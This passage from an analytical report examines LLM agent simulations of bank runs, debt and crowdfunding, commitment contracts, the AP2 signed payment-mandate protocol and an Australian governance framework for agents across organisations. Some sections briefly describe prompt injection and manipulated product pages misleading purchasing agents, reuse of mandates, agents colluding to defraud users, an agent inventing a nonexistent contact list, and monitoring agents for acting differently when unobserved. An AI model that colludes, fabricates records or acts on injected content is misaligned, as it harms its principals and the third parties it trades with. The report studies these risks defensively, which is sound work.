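Idowu and colleagues also suggest using different models, since copies of one model may reach the same strategy independently. They cite Keppo and colleagues, who found that more sellers and a greater variety of algorithms reduced collusion. Mixing models brought no clear benefit in *Institutional AI*. Without rules, average tiers were 2.93 to 3.60 for mixed pairs and 2.80 to 3.20 for identical pairs.

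Penalties also need a target that cannot easily disappear. A developer can copy a banned agent, change it slightly and release it under a new name. Fining the company that uses the agent avoids this problem, as long as the company can't move its business to a new account. Penalties must also allow useful coordination, which other mechanisms, such as commitment agreements, are meant to support. Two suppliers that agree on a common size for shipping pallets will change their orders at the same time, and a detector that tracks only quantities could wrongly flag this as a cartel.

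## Commitment agreements against simulated bank runs and debt defaults

Fines discourage agents from acting together, but some groups fail because their members don't act together enough. A sound bank can repay all its depositors if most leave their money in, yet it can collapse if they all rush to withdraw it. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) built three simulations of this problem, called FRAIL, and tested whether binding promises to stay would prevent the collapse.

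### How careful exits ruin a sound bank

In the bank-run game, fifteen depositors each have about one unit of money in a bank. In each of twelve rounds, a depositor either leaves its deposit in or withdraws all of it. Withdrawing pays 1 per unit, and staying until the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank has 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early.

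If everybody stays, the bank collects 18.18, owes 16.71 and keeps 1.47. Once its cash is gone, it must sell 1.18 units of assets to pay out one unit. Those assets would have brought in 1.33 at the end, and the bank would have owed the depositor only 1.114, so each unit withdrawn costs the bank about 0.22. The bank fails after 8.48 units of withdrawals, when its remaining assets no longer cover its remaining debts, so with equal deposits the ninth depositor to leave causes the failure.

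The six depositors still in the bank would then get about 0.82 each. A depositor that can choose only once therefore compares a certain 1 from leaving with 1.114 if it stays and the bank survives, or 0.82 if the bank fails. It should leave if it thinks the chance of failure is above 39%. Leaving is sensible for that depositor, but it brings the bank closer to failure and gives the others more reason to leave.

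The debt game has eight creditors and a borrower whose assets don't start paying out until round four. Two creditors' claims fall due in each of rounds one, three, five and seven. A creditor whose claim is due can demand repayment or extend the loan by a round, and a loan extended to the end pays 1.149. If both creditors due in round one demand repayment, the borrower must pay 2.04. It has 0.20 in cash and raises the rest by selling assets worth 2.63 at maturity at a 30% discount. That leaves 6.87 in assets against the 6.89 it will owe the other six creditors, so it defaults at once. Any two repayments before round four have the same effect.

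In the crowdfunding game, fifteen backers have one unit each and a project needs fourteen units, so it fails if more than one backer holds out. Backers can pledge in any of nine rounds. Money earns 3% a round in the bank and nothing once pledged, but a launched project pays 1.15 per unit. A backer whose money would be tied up for five rounds would earn more by keeping it in the bank, where five rounds of interest come to 15.9%, so each backer would prefer the others to pledge first. Failure is much milder here, because backers get their pledges back.

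### Three kinds of commitment

Without a mechanism, the agents can't communicate, and they see only their own position and the overall finances at the end of the previous round. Fu and colleagues compared this baseline with three contracts, each based on a real financial practice: retention offers for depositors, standstill agreements between a debtor and its lenders, and the coalitions that banks once formed through their clearing houses.

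| | Paid commitment | Solicited agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Bank, borrower or founder | Bank, borrower or founder | Participants |
| Who pays | The party that made the offer, if it succeeds | Nobody | Nobody |
| How a member leaves | Only when the agreed period ends | With one round's notice | With notice (three rounds in the bank game), and no return |
| Who sees what | Everyone sees the total compensation owed; the proposer chooses which individual terms to reveal | Signers see the total committed; the proposer may show it to others | Members see names, balances, the total and exit requests; outsiders see the total if a majority votes to show it |

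Joining an agreement is voluntary, but the simulator enforces every commitment, so a committed depositor that tries to withdraw remains in the bank. Participants can withhold information but not falsify it.

### What the contracts changed

The researchers tested seven models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played every combination of game and contract five times, with copies of itself in all the roles. The table shows the number of successes in 35 games and the average welfare, scaled from 0 (the worst total the game can produce) to 1 (the best).

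| | No mechanism | Paid commitment | Solicited agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 0.215 (8) | 0.507 (19) | 0.615 (25) | 0.737 (26) |
| Debt | 0.168 (6) | 0.514 (18) | 0.627 (22) | 0.555 (20) |
| Crowdfunding | 0.792 (27) | 0.819 (34) | 0.876 (30) | 0.921 (30) |

Without a mechanism, 77% of the banks and 83% of the borrowers failed, although nobody had told the agents to cause trouble. Of the 29 borrowers that defaulted, 26 did so before their first assets matured. The bank failed in all five games with four of the models, but never with DeepSeek's model.

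Coalitions cut the bank failure rate to 26%. All nine failures came from the two GPT models among the seven tested, which lost nine of their ten games. In the debt simulations, solicited agreements did best, possibly because the borrower knows which claims fall due first and can approach those creditors directly, while a coalition depends on those creditors deciding to join.

Claude Sonnet 5 launched all five crowdfunding projects when the founder could pay for pledges, and none otherwise. Yet average welfare in those games was 0.588, lower than the 0.630 it reached without a mechanism, when every project failed. A late launch can be worse than no launch because money in an unfinished pool earns no interest.

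### Why paying for commitment did not help the bank

Payoffs are measured on a scale like the one for welfare. Paid commitments raised the participants' average payoff across the three games from 0.398 to 0.688. The payoff of the bank, borrower or founder stayed at about 0.35 under paid commitments, but rose under the unpaid contracts, to 0.624 with solicited agreements and 0.668 with coalitions.

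The bank makes a profit of 1.47 if everyone stays, and a bonus of 0.05 to each of fifteen depositors would transfer about half of that to them. Promising the bonuses also weakens the bank, because the simulator counts them as debt when it checks the bank's solvency. With 0.75 in bonuses promised, the bank fails after about 5 units of withdrawals instead of 8.48.

The bank can make up for this by locking in more deposits. If it pays nothing, it can't fail once 6.52 of the 15 units are locked in, because it can survive the withdrawal of the other 8.48. If it pays 0.05 for each locked unit, it needs to lock in about 8.5. The bank agents used paid offers sparingly and locked in an average of 8.9 units, compared with 10.2 under solicited agreements and 11.9 in coalitions. A payment can still be worthwhile if it persuades a depositor who would otherwise leave, but paying those who would have stayed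 anyway wastes scarce capital.

### Why early commitment mattered

Fu and colleagues report that 82% of games succeeded when more than 45% of the funds were committed within three rounds, compared with 37% when at most 10% were. They attribute this to confidence, with agents who see that others have committed expecting the institution to survive and so staying too. Among depositors who had not committed, the average reported chance of withdrawing stayed near 20% with a coalition but rose towards 53% with no mechanism.

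In the bank game, though, much of the effect may come simply from the amount of money locked in. Locking in 6.52 units, or 43% of deposits, rules out failure, so a bank just above the 45% line is safe whatever the other depositors believe, as long as it has promised no bonuses and nobody gives notice. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone. Outsiders also don't know a coalition's size unless its members vote to announce it, so many may have stayed calm only because they saw few withdrawals.

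Another weakness of the comparison is that the low-commitment group includes all the games with no mechanism. Without those games, the success rate in bank runs still rises from 58% in the games with the least early commitment to 91% in those with the most. But agents willing to sign early are probably also less inclined to run. To test whether commitments reassure other depositors, apart from the direct effect of keeping the committed money in the bank, an experimenter could announce a commitment of 5 units, too few to guarantee survival, in a random half of the games and see whether the other depositors withdraw less.

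### A 5% chance, taken twelve times

Each round, every agent reports a probability of leaving, from 0 to 100%, and the simulator uses it to decide at random whether the agent leaves. Withdrawals are final under the protocol because they cover the whole deposit and the money leaves the bank, so a depositor's cumulative chance of leaving rises with each round. A depositor that reports 5% every round has a 46% chance of leaving within twelve rounds, and fifteen such depositors produce an average of 6.9 exits. In about one game in five, nine or more leave and the bank fails. If they all report 10%, it fails in about nine games out of ten.

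The agents could not allow for this because their prompt explained the random draw but did not give the round number or the length of the game. One Claude depositor cited 5.604 units of commitments and no withdrawals as evidence of stability. It reported a 5% chance of leaving, which probably meant that it intended to stay.

This does not explain most of the failures. In games without a mechanism, the average reported probability rose far above 5%. Fu and colleagues also tested four of the models in an easier version of the game, in which the bank has more cash and better assets and can survive eleven exits. Depositors reporting 5% would break that bank less than once in a hundred games, but it failed in 17 of 20. The problem also affects the debt game less, because creditors decide only when their claims are due. If each reported 5%, about one borrower in twenty would default before round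 four, far fewer than the 26 in 35 that did.

The random draw could still have started some runs, since each accidental exit is bad news for the other depositors. It also makes the contracts look more effective than they are, because a commitment sets the probability of leaving to zero and so prevents accidental exits as well as panic. The researchers suggest further tests in which agents simply choose to stay or leave. Until someone runs them, the 77% is best read as the failure rate when agents state a probability of leaving.

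The wording of the prompt may also matter. Its only advice on interpreting the bank's situation was that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of higher risk. It didn't mention that the bank could survive eight exits, although an agent could work this out from the figures it had. A fairer prompt would include both points or neither.

### Copies, perfect enforcement and small samples

Every role in a game used the same model, so if that model tended to panic, all fifteen depositors had that tendency. If a bank's customers used all seven models equally, about four of the fifteen would use a GPT model, too few to make the bank fail on their own. Mixing models could make a bank safer, but it could also leave a coalition with members that don't trust each other. In the paid and solicited versions, the bank also used the same model as its depositors, so a poor result may reflect weak offers from the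 bank as much as reluctant customers.

Perfect enforcement is an even stronger assumption. In practice, a bank can refuse to release a fixed-term deposit early, but if a creditor breaks a standstill agreement, the other parties may have to go to court after the money has gone. The simulator also guarantees that every announced total is true. Agents can sign at the start of each round, before anyone can withdraw, and a limit on withdrawals prevents a bank without bonuses to pay from failing before round three. A real run may leave less time. Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day in March 2023.

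With five games per combination, the results for single models are very uncertain. Five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate from 0 to 43%. GPT-5.6 Terra lost all five banks with a coalition under normal conditions but saved three of five in a harsher version where about four exits are enough to break the bank. This difference is probably due to chance or some quirk of the prompts.

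Pooling the models gives firmer results. All three contracts raised average welfare in all three games, with large gains in the bank and debt games. The ranking of the contracts is much less certain, since coalitions saved just one more bank than solicited agreements and two fewer borrowers. The leading contract in each of these two games also came first under easier and harsher conditions, which gives the ranking some support, but only four models took part.

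### Contracts and mediators in simpler games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation in four classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Without a mechanism, the six models in the study mostly defected and achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation.

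Contracts between the players raised this to 80%. For example, if a lone defector must pay the other player 2, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 2 whatever the other player does, so both cooperate. Mediation, which lets players hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public, reached 70%. If the plan is, for example, to cooperate when both players delegate and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone, delegating is never worse than defecting. Playing repeatedly with the same partner reached 59%, while giving players access to a new partner's record reached no more than 32%.

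Payments worked best in these games but were the weakest of the three contracts in FRAIL's bank and debt games, probably because of who pays. Tewolde and colleagues' players pay each other, so a payment doesn't change the total to be shared. In FRAIL, the bank promises the payment, and the promise uses up the capital that keeps it solvent. Depositors who compensated each other for staying would avoid that problem, but nobody has tested this in FRAIL.

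The mediator suggests another improvement to FRAIL's agreements. A depositor that signs one is locked in even if nobody else signs, so signing first is risky. An agreement could instead bind signers only once depositors with at least 6.52 units in total have signed, so that no signer would be trapped in a failing bank with too few others. However, depositors might leave before enough had signed.

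CoopEval also mixed different models in the same game, which makes its evidence on contracts and mediation more relevant to open markets than tests on copies of one model. A group often needed only one well-drafted proposal, because the players voted on which to adopt. Some weaker models still struggled. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recognised that delegating was best but then chose its action at random to "stay unpredictable". *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) comes closer to trade by using a marketplace for several goods. It adds sanctions and a judicial process to the mechanisms and has language-model attackers try to exploit them.

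### Contagion between banks

FRAIL has a single bank, but in a real crisis depositors also watch what happens to other banks. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank. Each had 50 depositors, played by the small model GPT-4.1 mini. Depositors could withdraw or stay, and could post messages that their contacts read in the next round. FRAIL's bank has the same proportions of cash, assets and returns as this study's Silicon Valley Bank.

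In the main language-model run, Silicon Valley Bank failed first, then First Republic, and the regional bank survived, as in 2023. But the researchers scripted part of the first two banks' history to match real events, so the order is weak evidence that the model can predict a crisis. Across the simulation, 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5% of insured ones. The published prompt for uninsured depositors included a warning that they would probably lose most or all of their money if the bank failed.

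The researchers then switched on and off the different routes by which panic could spread, running each setting 20 times. First Republic failed in 20% of runs when only the links between the two banks' depositors were active, and in 5% when only the networks within each bank were. With both active, it failed in 65% of runs, and adding a direct spillover of bad news from one bank to the other raised this to 85%. Rajan and Ruaño place a tipping point at a spillover rate of about 0.10, but First Republic already failed in most runs with no spillover. Replacing the language model with a simple formula gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the connections mattered more than how the agents reasoned.

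Saving one bank with a commitment agreement may not be enough. A depositor that has locked its money in one bank and needs cash will have to withdraw it from another. The agreement could therefore shift withdrawals to a bank that has no agreement, and only a simulation with several banks would show this.

Agents can also coordinate privately to commit fraud. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, instructed groups of agents to defraud other users of a simulated social network and found that more capable models generally succeeded more often. FRAIL's depositors were not told to defraud anyone and could not lie about what they had committed. A real coalition would need an outside party to verify its members and balances. Otherwise, a fraudster could keep victims from leaving by announcing deposits that don't exist.

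### What a bank or supervisor could use

The 77% failure rate can't be used to estimate how likely a real bank is to fail. FRAIL has no deposit insurance or emergency central bank lending, and its designers set the figures so that failure was possible but avoidable. The study also doesn't show what people would do, or how an agent would behave if its owner had told it to keep a current account open for wages and rent.

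The method is more useful than the rates. A bank that expects customers to let agents manage their cash could run many copies of the common agents against a model of its own balance sheet. It could then calculate how much money must stay deposited for it to survive, as with the 6.52 units, and compare this with the deposits that customers can't withdraw at short notice. A supervisor could ask how many depositors rely on the same model, since copies of it may withdraw at the same time.

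The results also support preparing agreements before a crisis. A borrower could negotiate standstill terms with its lenders when it takes out the loans, so that the lenders' agents only have to confirm them later. Asking for commitments in the middle of a run might alarm depositors, who may wonder why the bank needs them. In FRAIL the contracts were available from the first round, before anyone had withdrawn, so the experiment didn't test whether the same offer would still work after the first five customers had left.

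## Signed payment mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

FRAIL's simulator guaranteed that every commitment was genuine, but a shop that receives an order from a buyer's agent has no such guarantee. Online payment systems are designed for a person pressing the "buy" button. When an agent pays instead, the seller and the bank need another way to tell that its principal agreed to the purchase, and a record that will convince others if the principal later objects.

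The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a published set of rules for creating and checking such records. Google announced it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version mainly covered purchases that the principal approves in person. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases that an agent completes while the principal is away.

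### What the mandates contain and who signs them

A signed mandate is a cryptographically signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The signer signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it was signed with that secret key and has not been changed since.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, authorising one particular order.

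| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Open form | Acceptable items, quantities and sellers | Highest amount, acceptable payees and payment methods, payment dates |
| Closed form | The order, signed by the seller | Exact amount, payee and payment method |
| Who checks it | The seller | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment details, and the payment processor takes the payment for the seller. The principal reads and approves mandates on a screen that AP2 calls the trusted surface. One company can fill several of these roles.

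AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface therefore must not use a language model, and every check must run in ordinary code, even at a company whose agent handles the conversation.

A principal who is present sees the finished order and approves closed versions of both mandates. The specification notes that an ordinary online checkout could often serve the same purpose. A principal who is about to leave approves open mandates instead, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. The open mandates identify that key, so a different agent that obtained them could not use them.

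A principal with a digital credential from an outside issuer can sign a mandate with their own key, but AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent show the approval screen and sign with the company's key. In the second case, the proof of consent comes from the company whose agent did the shopping, which is a weakness if the principal and that company later disagree.

### Buying paper while the principal is away

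Suppose an office manager tells an agent to "restock printer paper, at most $200, by Friday". Under AP2, the purchase could go like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. They allow four boxes of paper with either of two item IDs, from either of two shops, for at most $200, with payment by Friday.
2. The manager reads them on the trusted surface, approves them with a face scan and leaves.
3. The agent finds four boxes for $190 at one of the shops. The shop signs an order that lists the items and the price.
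4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the cryptographic fingerprint of the shop's order, so nobody can use the payment for a different order.
5. The credential provider checks the amount, the payee and the card against the open payment mandate. It then issues a token that the shop can use to collect this payment.
6. The shop checks the order against the open checkout mandate and passes the token to its payment processor, which confirms that the token belongs to this order. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

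The $200 limit is in the payment mandate, so the agent can bargain without showing the shop the limit. Rowan's agent in Project Deal, by contrast, advertised its whole budget. A shop that processes its own payments could see the limit, but only after signing a price. If the agent bought paper there every month, the shop could use the limit to price the next order.

Dividing the information this way also leaves only the shop to compare the items with the manager's list, and the shop profits from the sale. If it skipped the check, the credential provider would not notice, because it sees only the payment side. Any mismatch would be found only if somebody put the two sets of records together in a dispute.

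### An offer at $210

If the cheapest offer is $210, the agent can keep looking until Friday or ask the manager to approve the higher price. If it tries to pay anyway, the credential provider must refuse and return a signed receipt with an error code. AP2 does not specify which code applies, so the result for the manager would depend on the developer's choice. Developers could choose "invalid_mandate", which ends the attempt, or "unresolved_constraint", which can bring the manager back to approve the $210 order directly.

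The agent can't avoid the limit by splitting the purchase into two $105 orders of two boxes, because the checkout mandate requires all four boxes in one order. The protection against buying twice is weaker because the limit applies to each payment, so two $190 orders of four boxes would both pass. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the seller or payment company has rejected the earlier attempt, but the credential provider and the payment processor may choose whether to reject a second use. If the agent's own safeguard failed and neither company rejected the second use, the office could receive eight boxes and a bill for $380. Gao's example of the customer-service credits has the same problem. A compulsory check by the credential provider would prevent the duplicate purchase.

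A small inconsistency in the documentation could also cause errors. AP2 defines the limit in cents, so $200 should appear as 20000, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed that example might enter 200, which other software would read as $2.

### Which wishes software can check

A mandate is a narrow stakeholder model. It covers only the wishes that sellers and payment companies can test against data they already have.

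| The manager's wish | Can AP2's standard constraints check it? |
|---|---|
| Spend at most $200 | Yes, from the payment amount |
| Buy only from these two shops | Yes, from the list of sellers |
| Pay by Friday | Yes, from the payment date |
| Receive the paper by Friday | No |
| Get paper that suits the printer | Only if the list contains suitable item IDs |
| Get good value | No |
| Buy only if stock is low | No |

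The manager said "by Friday" and almost certainly meant delivery, but the date constraint covers only payment. Developers can add new constraints, such as one requiring the seller's order to promise delivery by a certain day. However, a seller or payment company that does not recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, so the agent could buy only from sellers that support it. The software would still check only the promised date, not whether the goods arrived.

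Suitability depends on who writes the list, and the agent drafts it. The manager will probably read the product names and ignore the ID codes, but the check uses the codes. If the agent put the name "A4 paper" next to the code for A3, the manager might approve the mandate and the wrong paper would pass the check. The trusted surface could reduce this risk by taking product names directly from the seller's catalogue.

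A spending limit can only cap how much an agent overpays. Suppose the paper normally costs $160. An agent that pays $199 has still followed its mandate, even if the other approved shop charges $160. If the mandate allows one such order a month for a year, the office could overpay by up to 12 × $40 = $480. AP2 also has a budget constraint for repeat purchases, and a $2,000 budget would reduce the possible overpayment to $80. But if the normal price rose to $180, the budget would run out after 11 months.

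The duplicate snowboard purchase in Project Deal would also have passed these checks, because a mandate does not record what the principal already owns. An agent therefore needs both a mandate and a fuller brief, such as one based on an interview.

### When the principal disputes the charge

Suppose the manager asks the card company to reverse the payment. The shop or the agent can supply the checkout mandate and its receipt, and any of the payment companies can supply the payment mandate and its receipt. Whoever examines the dispute verifies the signatures, recalculates the fingerprint of the order and confirms that all the records belong together. How much this helps depends on the complaint:

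- If the manager denies approving any purchase, the open mandates are evidence of approval. The evidence is stronger if the manager's own credential signed them than if the agent's provider did.
- If the manager says that the price was above the limit, the records settle the matter.
- If the shop sent A3 paper instead of the A4 in the order, the records prove what the agent ordered but not what was in the box. The receipts cover the order and the payment, not the delivery.
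- If the agent ordered A3 because of its own mistake in the list, the records support the shop. The manager's real complaint is against the agent's provider.

AP2 does not allocate liability for bad transactions. Its documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the seller, the card issuer and a payment company as parties that might be responsible, and offers the records as evidence that payment networks can use when they set their own rules. The specification does not cover how to resolve disputes or how long to keep the records. Liability would still depend on card rules, contracts and consumer law, though companies that trade regularly could agree in advance who pays.

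Who has to pay would affect how carefully companies build agents. If the principal had to pay for everything within the mandate, the agent's provider would have little financial reason to prevent mistakes below $200. If the provider had to pay, it would have a reason to improve the agent, but it might also make the agent ask for approval so often that it saved no time.

Holding the money until the buyer accepts the goods would help when the shop sends the wrong ones. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes a system that does this, the Agent Commerce Protocol. It keeps the payment in escrow while an evaluator agent judges whether the delivery meets the agreed terms. This makes the evaluator a new target for manipulation, and someone would still have to open the box to check a delivery of printer paper.

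### Identity, deposits and reputation

A mandate gives the shop a reason to trust the buyer's agent, but it gives the buyer little reason to trust the shop. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six possible grounds for trust between agents. The paper order can illustrate them:

| Ground for trust | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credential from a third party | A certificate identifies the shop's owner | It may be out of date |
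| The agent's own description | The shop's agent lists what it sells | Nobody has verified it |
| Proof | A signature shows what the manager approved | It covers only what software can verify |
| Deposit | The shop loses money if it cheats | Somebody must detect the cheating |
| Reputation | Earlier buyers rated the shop | Fake accounts can post ratings, and new shops have none |
| Constraint | The agent can't make a payment above $200 | It also blocks some good purchases |

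AP2 relies mainly on proof and constraint, so that an agent need not be trustworthy, and leaves identifying agents to other protocols. Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They recommend proof and deposits for actions with serious consequences, credentials for identifying and finding partners, and reputation as an additional signal. They add that reputation is a weaker guide to language models than to people, because someone can manipulate an agent with an excellent record during a conversation.

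The rule for fines also applies to deposits. If a shop can take $200 and send nothing, with a 50% chance of losing its deposit, the deposit must be at least $400. But if the shop cheats 50 buyers in one afternoon, it gains $10,000, so the deposit would have to be at least $20,000. The deposit must therefore grow with the value of the shop's undelivered orders, and an honest small shop may not be able to afford it.

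Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard, combines several of these grounds in public registries where agents can list their identity, collect feedback and have their work checked. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the standard is meant to use customer feedback for small tasks and stronger evidence, such as deposits or cryptographic proof, when more is at stake. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites research by Xiong and colleagues, who found that many early registrations were placeholders with no active agent behind them. A buyer's agent would therefore still have to check that a shop listed in such a registry exists.

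### Security tests and adoption

In the most detailed evaluation of version 0.2, *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) built their own deployment because they found no complete public one to test. They identified 48 threats, rated eight as high risk and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. Their main conclusion is that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the principal wanted, because an agent may act on manipulated information before anyone signs. For example, a misleading product page could lead the agent to choose poor-quality paper without invalidating any signature.

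The number of high-risk threats depends on how Aviv and colleagues calculated their scores. They averaged a conventional severity score with an agent score, which covers features of AI agents such as autonomy and unpredictability, and reduced the result by 3% because the attacks were only demonstrations. Manipulated information had a conventional score of 8.3 and an agent score of 6.5, for a final score of 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. Reuse of a mandate had a conventional score of 8.9 but an agent score of only 4.0 in the simplest setup, for a final score of 6.3. A bank might reasonably give the conventional score more weight and rank reuse first. None of these scores estimates how often an attack would happen.

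One of the evaluation's four authors works at Intuit, a launch partner of the protocol according to the online textbook chapter *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. The evaluation is therefore not fully independent, although its conclusions are critical. Aviv and colleagues also describe two studies of the protocol's first version. These found that malicious content could distort an agent's product rankings and that attackers could reuse mandates. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse.

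There is little evidence of AP2's adoption. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues described it as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. They considered the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, more mature because it was already in live use. AP2 has since been included in the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for online orders that specifies where each mandate goes in an order. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is continuing work on the AP2 specification. These steps make AP2 easier to adopt but do not show how many shops use it, and its own code samples use mock payment providers.

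The published material also does not show that mandates reduce errors or fraud. A payment company could test this by requiring mandates for a random half of agent purchases and comparing dispute rates. It should count unauthorised payments separately from complaints about quality or value, which mandates should reduce much less. The trial would have to be large because disputes are rare. If 20 in every 10,000 purchases led to a dispute, reliably detecting a fall to 10 would take about 23,500 purchases in each group.

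## The Australian framework for testing and governing agents across organisations

A signed mandate can show what one principal authorised, but companies whose agents deal with each other also have to agree on what their terms mean, how to test the agents together and when to switch them off. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a framework for these decisions on 10 August 2026. Five researchers at the Gradient Institute wrote it as a follow-up to the institute's 2025 report, which covered agents inside a single organisation. For each kind of failure, the framework lists controls that might help and who could apply them, and companies choose controls according to the stakes. It is not a regulation and makes no policy recommendations.

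### Three tiers

The framework sorts deployments by the least governance that any two of the interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Example | Basis for trust | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | A help-desk agent passes requests to the same company's IT agents | The company knows where each agent came from | The company |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | Sellers' pricing agents compete in one online marketplace | An agreement or a platform binds the participants | Each company for its own agents, and the group or platform for what passes between them |
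| No central authority | A purchasing agent deals with unknown sellers on the open web | Only what the agent can verify | Each company for its own agents, and otherwise nobody unless participants adopt common standards |

Suppose two agents keep misreading each other's messages. A company that owns both can fix both. If a supplier owns one, the company can fix its own agent but has to persuade the supplier to fix the other. On the open web, the company may not know whom to ask, or whether the other party is an agent.

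An organisation that controls the whole environment can remove a faulty agent from it. In AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Sage eventually banned the agent that had invented it. A company can also ban its own agents. It can stop dealing with a supplier's faulty agent, but it can't prevent that agent from misleading other customers.

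The institute says the tier results from a company's deployment decisions, not from how capable its agents are. But its warning about customer-service systems suggests that companies don't always choose it. If a company builds a chatbot for people and a customer sends an agent to use it, the system then includes an agent that the company does not govern. The company may not notice, since the messages arrive through the same chat window.

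In the open tier, the framework advises companies to treat every counterparty as a possible attacker. Companies can restrict their own agent to a few actions that do little harm, or join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The systems behind these standards are still immature. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. In a market like this, many of the favourable reviews a purchasing agent counted might come from accounts run by one seller.

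### The agreement and the infrastructure

In the middle tier, the common rules have two layers. The agreement layer is what the organisations commit to, including shared definitions, joint tests, incident reports and a dispute procedure. The infrastructure layer is the technical systems their agents use, such as message formats, identity checks, logs and monitoring. The participants can set the rules together, or a platform can set them as a condition of entry.

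The organisations' interests may coincide or conflict. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks jointly improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The framework's example of conflict is Walmart's negotiations with its suppliers.

Each layer depends on the other. A message format can require every order to include a deadline, but it can't ensure that both agents interpret it the same way. If the supplier's agent treats a Friday deadline as the dispatch date and the buyer's agent treats it as the arrival date, goods sent on Friday that arrive on Monday will be on time in the supplier's records and late in the buyer's. The agreement therefore has to define what "deadline" means, and the software can then reject orders that don't include one.

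The institute also recommends that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before a deal becomes binding. Comparing the statements would reveal a difference in price or quantity, but not the misunderstanding about Friday if both contained only "deadline: Friday". The deadline field should therefore specify the warehouse where the goods must arrive and the time by which they must get there.

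In another of the framework's examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, staff could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have set the servers aside. A signed mandate for $20,000 would not have prevented this unless the buyer could revoke it in time. The agent needs to check the current limit when it commits to the deal, and a clearance period would give people time to stop a mistaken one.

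If the parties later disagree about what happened, each has records only of its own agent's actions. The framework recommends a common identity system that links every agent to its principal, a log that reveals tampering, and records that each company signs. A signed record can still be false, because the signature shows only that the company stands by its account.

Some problems appear only across the whole group. Suppose three energy retailers have 10,000 customers each, and every customer's agent always moves to the cheapest supplier. A retailer that cuts its price slightly could gain 20,000 customers at once, raise its price to cope with the demand, and then lose all 30,000 to the next cheapest. Only the platform can see this cycle, because each retailer sees just its own customers arriving and leaving. The platform could require a delay before each switch, or pause switching when too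 many agents move together.

### Bluffing, collusion and shared resources

Conflicting interests add problems that better communication cannot solve. An agent can misstate its principal's needs, exploit a flaw in the other agent's strategy, or build up trust with small deals and break it when more is at stake. A supplier's agent might fill twenty $500 orders properly and then take payment for a $50,000 order that the supplier can't deliver. Its record would have been perfect until then. The framework lists these controls for such bargaining and for two other problems:

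| | Each company | The agreement | The infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive bargaining | Have a person approve large or irreversible deals | Define acceptable conduct, name an arbitrator and allow time to cancel | Offer binding commitments, records of past conduct, and proof of claims that keeps private details hidden |
| Collusion | Limit free-text messages, monitor the agent's messages, reasoning and actions, and test whether it behaves differently when told that nobody is watching | Require every company to use these checks and share the results | Look for matching prices or bids across companies, and pause trading if necessary |
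| Overuse of a shared resource | None listed | Require usage limits or goals for preserving the resource, and test the agents together | Charge for use, set quotas, and slow or stop use when the total gets too high |

The company's own checks help least against collusion, because the company profits from it. Under the framework, the agreement should therefore require these checks. But if the sellers write the agreement themselves, they all have a reason to leave the requirement out, and the customers who would pay the higher prices have no say in it.

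A marketplace may have better incentives. In the two-firm market described earlier, dividing the market raises the firms' profits but lowers their total revenue from about $9,289 to $8,400 a round. A platform taking a 10% commission on sales would lose about $89 a round, so it would have a reason to stop the collusion. If sellers owned the platform, their extra profit of $711 would outweigh the lost commission.

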